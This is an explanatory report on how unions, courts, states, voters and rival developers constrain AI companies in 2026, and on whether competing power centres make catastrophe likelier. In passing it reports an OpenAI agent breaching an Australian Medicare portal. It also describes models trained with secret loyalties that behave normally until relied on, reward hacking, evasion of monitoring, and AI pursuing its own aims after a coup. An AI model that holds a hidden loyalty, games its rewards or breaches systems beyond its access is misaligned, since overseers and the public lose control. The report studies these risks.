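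OpenAI's staff may have had more success in opposing a political donation. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had planned to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a campaign fund that favours light regulation, but backed out amid strong objections from employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The fund was attracting bad publicity by then, which may have been enough to make him withdraw. Cancelling the donation also didn't hurt OpenAI's business, as giving up a large contract would have.

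### Union contracts

Unions can negotiate binding limits on how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America, which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement that ended the strike, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI, must disclose when material it gives a writer came from AI, and cannot use AI output to reduce a writer's credit. Writers may use AI if the studio consents. Video game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024 and won rules on consent and disclosure for digital copies of their voices and movements.

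The unions had leverage because the studios could not get scripts and performances elsewhere. The studios also had other reasons to accept the terms. Models wrote poor scripts in 2023, and American law gives no copyright to work without a human author, so a studio that replaced its writers could have lost control of its films. Unions will find it harder to keep such terms now that models write better. The agreements also bind only the employers who signed them, and developers can still sell the same models to anyone else.

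### Lawsuits

Copyright holders have won money more easily than control over how AI developers use their work. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, which the law permits, but that storing millions of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. It had a strong reason to settle, because a jury could have awarded up to $150,000 for each work. The settlement was larger than Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, though a year later the company took in $1.5 billion in about eight days.

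The case did not force Anthropic to withdraw a model, and the fair use ruling gave developers some assurance that they could keep training on books they had bought. The journalist John Carreyrou and other writers thought the settlement was too low. In December 2025 they separately sued six AI companies, complaining that class settlements dispose of valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*.

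On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the complaint relies partly on the executives' own statements about catastrophe. The groups argue that the companies are breaking California's law on unfair competition by endangering the public. To sue under that law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, which explains why the groups say, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that they had to divert resources from other work. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023. Even so, a judge may well hesitate to halt an industry under a general business statute, and so far the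 suit has produced only publicity.

State attorneys general are better placed to sue, because they can act for the public without showing a loss of their own. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. If Florida's motion caused the pause, the suit achieved more than any other against a frontier developer. But the judge had not ruled, and OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and had just endorsed a slowdown. In October eight more states sued the company, partly to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure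 that those models share human values.

Other litigants want faster development. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that public statements by the companies' chief executives about slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. They argue that slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

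TechSpot reported in November 2026 that 42 attorneys general had also objected to a sale of users' chats in the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented companions. The bankruptcy gave them an unusually good chance to intervene because a bankrupt company needs a judge's approval to sell its assets. If the court approves the sale, the winning bidder will get adult users' data but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18, according to Character.AI's December announcement. The attorneys general may have secured the exception for minors, but a buyer already had reason to avoid those records because families had sued the company over the deaths of young users.

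### Classrooms and freeways

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on students' use of generative AI. New York City's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). A district can do this without a developer's agreement because it runs the classrooms and chooses the software. But it has little authority outside school, so some of the use will probably move to pupils' phones at home.

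California had more control over Waymo, because the company cannot serve the state's cities without using its roads. On 11 November the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, Fortune reported. It had already paused them once in 2026, so it might have done so again without an order. The restriction was also narrow, since Waymo's cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But a regulator that controls permission to drive can act on a particular failure without proving that the cars are more dangerous overall.

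### Data centres

Local opposition has had its largest measurable effect on data centres. Several organisations count the affected projects, and their totals differ mainly because they use different criteria. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* covers projects that local opposition blocked or delayed, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the same tracker's second-quarter figures. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations, as does the research firm Relae, whose figures appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

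| Source | Period in 2026 | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | January to March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| TechSpot | April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | January to September | Cancelled after sustained opposition | Not given | At least $260 billion |
| Heatmap News | July to September | Cancelled after sustained opposition | Not given | About $130 billion |
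| McLaren | July to September | Stopped by community pushback | 16 | $64 billion |

Heatmap's total is probably the best, because it leaves out delays and covers nine months. It may be too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their expected cost. A project that failed after opposition may also have failed for another reason, such as losing its financing, its customer or its grid connection. Heatmap found that about half the projects that met opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled, but this is weak evidence of opposition's effect without the rate for unopposed projects. Relae's smaller count gives clearer evidence of cause, because local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects it counted and stopped four more with zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five.

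State governments have since moved to restrict data centres too. The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, paused construction of about 1,800 pending audits of their effects on water, power and local communities, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. New York imposed a moratorium on new, very large data centres, and Maine's legislature came within one House vote of a statewide ban. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that Heatmap's total excludes some projects the Texas and New York measures have stalled. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes how officials elsewhere have begun to restrict data centres before anyone proposes one.

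A statewide pause is harder to evade than a county's, and probably harder to defeat in court. Hill County in Texas imposed a one-year ban on data centres in its rural areas, but rescinded it after a developer sued. Such suits are mostly about whether local officials have the power to impose these rules, and a state government's power to do so is less open to challenge.

None of these figures is evidence that anyone lost access to an AI model. The largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, and some construction can move. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites a $15 billion expansion that Google announced in Malaysia. But Anthropic is short of computing power, so refusals to allow construction may already be making AI more expensive or limiting how much of it developers can sell.

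### What voters want, and what they have got

Americans were already wary of AI before the backlash against data centres. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. In August 2026 a poll by Heatmap and Embold Research found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home, up from roughly half a year earlier. In the NBC exit poll at the November midterm elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

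It is less clear that these views decided many votes. The Cato analysis cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In Ohio, 55% of voters called them a crucial or major factor. Both results can hold because a voter can care about a data centre and still care more about prices.

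Two networks of campaign funds spent heavily on AI policy. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First, which Amodei and Anthropic help to fund and which favours stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence that its money worked, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. By late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis described in HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

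Leading the Future and Public First competed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost narrowly. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that his opponent, Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on building data centres. An ally of Bores told Axios that he had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. The industry's money may have kept one critic out of Congress, but it did not win the seat for a supporter of light regulation. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

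In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. In Texas, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Gina Hinojosa used voters' unease about data centres in her successful campaign for governor, and Republicans lost nearly all of the statewide races despite roughly $224 million from Elon Musk. Governor Abbott lost even though he had paused data centre construction. A strong national swing to the Democrats could explain most of these results without AI.

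The new majority can now hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it has so far done less to change what developers may do, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. City ballots had a more immediate effect because voters did not have to persuade a legislature to act. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, though Cato notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only added an approval process.

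### When outside pressure works

A legal veto has been the most reliable way to constrain developers because it doesn't require many people to refuse together. One agency could keep Waymo off the freeways, whereas Google's employees needed thousands of signatures to end a single contract. But the veto has to cover the place a developer needs. One county's refusal raises the cost of a data centre, while a large state can rule out many sites at once.

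To change how AI is used, people without a veto need to control something the other side cannot replace. Television writers had this leverage in 2023, but most individual AI researchers do not. Organisation also seems to matter as much as skill, because the writers could stop work together and their union could sign an agreement. Copyright holders controlled books that developers wanted, but after a court ruled that training on them was lawful, developers no longer needed permission to train on copies they had bought.

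People can organise more easily against something visible. They can see a building or a car in the wrong lane, and employees can make a clear demand about a named military contract, but a change in how a model answers questions is much harder to notice. Visibility can also lead people to oppose the wrong thing. Residents often fight a data centre because of its noise, water use or effect on their electricity bills, and a developer can meet some of these objections without changing its models. Anthropic, for example, has promised to cover costs tied to its data centres.

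The people most worried about AI therefore tend not to be those best able to block it. Benton wants outside safety checks but cannot require them. A planning board can refuse a building, but it seldom asks what the computers inside will do. A state could try to make independent safety tests a condition of a construction permit. Developers would probably challenge its authority in court, as one did in Hill County, and would compare the cost of the tests with the cost of building in Malaysia. Moving would be less attractive if several large states set the same condition. Jedlička hopes for this kind of resistance early, while developers still need land, power and permission from people they have not replaced.

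## Whether many competing powers make catastrophe more or less likely

A planning board, a court or a chip maker can delay an AI developer, and a developer can refuse a ministry's request. Such obstacles make it harder for any one group to seize control, and they give outsiders a chance to catch mistakes, as Amazon's researchers did when they got past Fable 5's safeguards. But competing developers also have a reason to skimp on safeguards, and when many parties contribute to an accident, each can blame the others.

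Putting advanced AI under a single authority would largely reverse these effects. A project without rivals could take its time over testing, and everyone would know who was responsible for an accident. It might also miss a flaw that a competitor would have found, and if its leaders abused their position, perhaps nobody could remove them. (Bullock, Hammond and Krier's two dangers, a state that AI makes too strong and one that it makes too weak, are close to this pair.)

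### Coups without soldiers

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to obey them. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that these people mostly do what they expect the others to do, because nobody wants to end up on the losing side. A coup can therefore collapse once enough of them doubt it will succeed. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this obstacle, because machines loyal to one person would not need persuading. The plotters might use them to stage a military coup, build their own armed force or, if they already held office, dismantle the limits on their power one by one.

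They describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could make military and government AI systems obey him personally, then use them to replace people who might refuse illegal orders. Someone at an AI developer could train a secret loyalty into its models, which would behave normally until armies and ministries relied on them. Later models might inherit the loyalty if earlier ones helped build them. Finally, a few people could keep exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's, and use them for strategy, weapons design and hacking that would otherwise take thousands of experts.

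| Route | Who could block it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | Legislatures, courts, senior officers, the supplier | A say in how the systems are set up, before they replace people |
| Secret loyalty | Outside auditors, the developer's own staff, buyers who use several suppliers | Access to the model and its training records |
| Exclusive access | Rival developers, governments, cloud companies | Knowledge of what the developer runs internally |

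Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, and give several independent groups access to the strongest models. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one company and require it to obey the law.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic complicates the first of these safeguards. A model that refuses only illegal orders is compatible with a contract for "all lawful uses", but someone must decide which orders are legal, perhaps within minutes. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law, a supplier that trains a model to refuse orders may be manipulating the model. A developer that took precautions against a coup could therefore lose its military business if officials disagreed with it about the law.

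Secret loyalties seem the hardest to block, because the people who could object would not know about them. The best protection against exclusive access is a rival close behind, and the leading models currently overtake one another often. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) warns that a company whose AI improved itself might suddenly pull ahead. It also notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Any of the three could cut off a developer it distrusted, but a plotter would have only a few companies to win over. The secret US framework for reviewing models may make exclusive access slightly easier to exploit. It limits how many of a developer's employees can use a new model during the review, which makes theft less likely but leaves fewer people able to notice misuse.

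A coup could also increase the danger of losing control of the AI itself. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and could not easily have people check those systems. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotters would have put them in an ideal position to pursue those aims.

### Why rivals cut safeguards

A simple model from game theory explains how competition can lead developers to take risks that none of them wants. Suppose, in an invented example, that developers A and B compete for business worth 20. If both keep their safeguards, or both cut them, each gets half. If only one cuts them, it can release models sooner, so it takes 16 and leaves 4 for its rival. Each developer that cuts safeguards also makes an accident more likely, which costs A and B an average of 4 each. Whatever its rival does, a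 developer ends up with 2 more by cutting safeguards than by keeping them. But if both cut them, each ends up with 2 instead of the 10 it would have had if both had kept them.

| | B keeps safeguards | B cuts safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps safeguards | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A cuts safeguards | 12, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its safeguards, A gets 12 by cutting its own and 10 by keeping them. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 0 by keeping. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both cut and get 2, although both would prefer the 10 they would have got if both had kept their safeguards. A gains 6 in extra business by cutting and loses 4 from the added danger to itself, but this calculation leaves out the danger to B and any harm to the public.

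The result depends on how dangerous the developers think an accident would be. If A expected to lose more than 6 by cutting, it would hold back even if B went ahead. So people who disagree about whether competition is dangerous partly disagree about whether developers underestimate the risk to themselves.

Competition can also reward caution. In an essay quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Dario Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If such effects meant that cutting safeguards brought a developer 3 in extra business instead of 6, both developers would keep their safeguards. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which encourages others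 to race.

### Penalties, inspections and a second government

A government could fine any developer that cuts its safeguards. With a fine of 3, a developer that cut them alone would get 9, less than the 10 it would get by keeping them. If its rival also cut, it would get −1, less than the 0 it would get by keeping them. Both developers would therefore keep their safeguards, and neither would be fined. But if officials caught only one offender in four, the fine would have to be more than 8 to have the same effect.

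A and B could instead agree to keep their safeguards and let inspectors check. If A cheated, it would gain 2 in each period until the inspectors found out. B would then cut its safeguards too, and A would lose 8 in each period after that. Such an agreement can hold if inspectors work quickly and both sides expect to go on competing. It is much weaker if a few months of cheating could win the race, because the cheater would never face the later losses.

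Late information weakens penalties in the same way. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, officials could not investigate the breach, tighten their defences in response or consider it when deciding whether to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general sale midway through this period. Australia could have put pressure on OpenAI through its courts, regulators and public-sector software purchases, but the government did not yet know it had a reason to.

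Now suppose that A and B are in different countries, and only A's government imposes the fine of 3.

| Who faces the fine | What they do | A gets | B gets | Danger to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Both cut | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Both | Both keep | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Only A | A keeps, B cuts | 0 | 12 | 4 |

A's government halves the danger by acting alone, but its developer loses most of its business. If the government dropped the fine, A would cut too and get 2 instead of 0, but the danger would double. The two governments are now in much the same position as the two developers were.

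A's government could also make cutting less rewarding for B, for example by restricting its supply of chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that slowing down might have a similar effect. It estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers released less, Chinese ones would have less to copy, so the United States might keep its lead even if it slowed down without an agreement. A limited slowdown might therefore be less of a disadvantage than the table suggests. During a long one, however, Chinese developers could eventually close the gap by themselves.

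### Attempts at restraint in 2026

Many of the people in the AI race say they want it to slow down. In July, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government for help with a plan to slow it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

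Both leading developers have held back to some extent. OpenAI said on 26 August that it had paused some training and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for succeeding at tasks, was still on hold. But The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision is close to the reasoning in the payoff table.

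On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January, to strengthen its safeguards first. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he promised to extend the delay if progress was too slow. This is some evidence against Mowshowitz's conclusion, drawn from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. However, the delay is short, smaller experiments continue, and Anthropic had just completed its record share sale.

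Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only once adequate safeguards are in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, also says competition helps "prevent a concentration of power", so they want to limit competition between developers without ending it.

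They suggested *perplexity* as a yardstick, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers usually track it through a related number, *pretraining loss*, which they measure after the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text. A lower loss is better. Pachocki had published OpenAI's figures a week earlier, and he accepted that this would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

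Openness between rivals about their progress might have a drawback. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Adding teams could increase the danger, and so could telling them how close their rivals were, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to take risks. But without some of this information, no one can check whether rivals are keeping to a shared limit.

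Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomes shared measures but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The main one is that reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, can make a model much more capable without changing its loss. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his article. The capability score combines many tests, and higher is better.

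| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects such a limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which faulty rewards can teach a model to cheat to get a higher score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's point that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

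Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would be worse at predicting ordinary text, so it might stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, as one rule among several. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of how well they evade monitoring, outside auditors stationed at the companies, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. These measures are harder to game, but they require inspectors inside the companies, whereas perplexity is a single number that a company can report.

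### The antitrust obstacle

Even if developers agreed on a measure, American competition law might stop them from agreeing to a limit. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe work, but the court did not accept this as a reason to restrict competition. Developers who agreed not to train models above a certain level would be relying on a similar argument.

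The four subscribers who sued in September claim that the chief executives' public statements already amount to an illegal agreement. Pachocki's version of the limits may be legally safer because, as Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt them individually. Courts also tolerate common safety standards more readily than agreements to sell less, so developers could probably agree more easily to run the same tests than to stop training.

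A law would avoid most of this difficulty, since companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring. Amodei now says only a law can secure wide compliance. According to UA.News, he wants companies to assess risks before each new training run, report serious incidents publicly and give independent assessors the same access as employees. Faster incident reporting would at least have helped in a case like Australia's.

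### Handing decisions to AI

Competition may also push companies and governments to hand decisions from people to AI. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, both supported keeping people in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car, while Axios stood by its report.

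The distinction between delegating tasks and handing over control is clear at the extremes, but rivalry could blur it. If one army lets AI choose targets in seconds, an opponent that waits for a human decision may lose, even though both would prefer to wait. Each step would look like delegating a task. Kulveit and colleagues describe much the same process, which they call gradual disempowerment. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee who posts as roon as saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations have succeeded by giving more and more of themselves to AI.

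Mowshowitz thinks that none of the companies has a workable alternative, and that the only plan he knows of that is at least as good is not building superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, hopes people can stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI, but he does not expect this to succeed on the current path. Dividing power among companies would give little protection if they all let AI make their decisions, especially if they used copies of the same model.

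### One project instead of many

The simplest argument for a single project is that if A and B merged, cutting safeguards would add danger without bringing in extra business. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) adds another argument. The first organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would decide whom the AGI obeyed. If AGI then led quickly to far more capable systems, that organisation might be able to disarm every army and stop anyone else from catching up, which would in effect make it a world government. A company would be badly suited to this role, because its AI would answer to a chief executive or to shareholders. Its government would probably step in anyway, but in haste.

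Forethought concludes that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run by several democratic governments, so that if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The members would have fixed votes, weighted by country, so that none could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, with a set date for renegotiation, as Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, had in the 1960s. Countries outside the project would get large benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the models, rush to build their own or attack. Forethought deliberately leaves out other considerations that might count against such a project.

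In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson, who also helped write *AI-enabled coups*, concluded that merging Western efforts would probably be a mistake. A merger would end the race between Western companies but might intensify the one with China, and it would remove the rivals who could check a group trying to seize power.

The temporary arrangement could also fail if the AI obeyed the project's governing board, because a majority of the board could cancel the renegotiation and the other members might be unable to resist. The renegotiation date would protect them only if they kept some independent power, such as control over chip production or their own copies of the models.

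Other proposals are meant to end the race without merging the developers. Altman and Pachocki have suggested an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Some researchers go further and propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to cap the size of training runs and track the chips needed for them. Such an agreement would leave several powers able to check one another, but they would need to find hidden data centres quickly enough that cheating would not be worthwhile.

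### Evidence that would decide between the sides

Anthropic's delay will be an early test of whether competition drives developers to take risks. If the company is still unhappy with its safeguards in January but starts training because OpenAI is ahead, that would support the argument. If it waits while its rivals train, the pressure is weaker than the payoff table implies. Better evidence would come from comparing how long developers test new models when they are well ahead and when they are behind. If they test for just as long in both cases, ending competition would do little for safety.

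Researchers can also test how well outsiders detect secret loyalties by training such loyalties into models and asking auditors who do not know about them to investigate. If the auditors regularly missed the loyalties, having several suppliers and inspectors would offer much less protection than it appears to. Complete records of serious flaws, including who found each one and how soon governments learned of it, would help researchers determine whether dividing power catches errors.

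The most important evidence is probably how the best developer's lead over the rest changes as AI does more AI research. If the lead stays at a few weeks or months, rivals can keep checking one another, and the main task is to stop them from cutting safeguards. If it grows quickly, one developer will get too far ahead for its rivals to check, whether or not anyone chose to concentrate power, and it will matter more who can control that developer.
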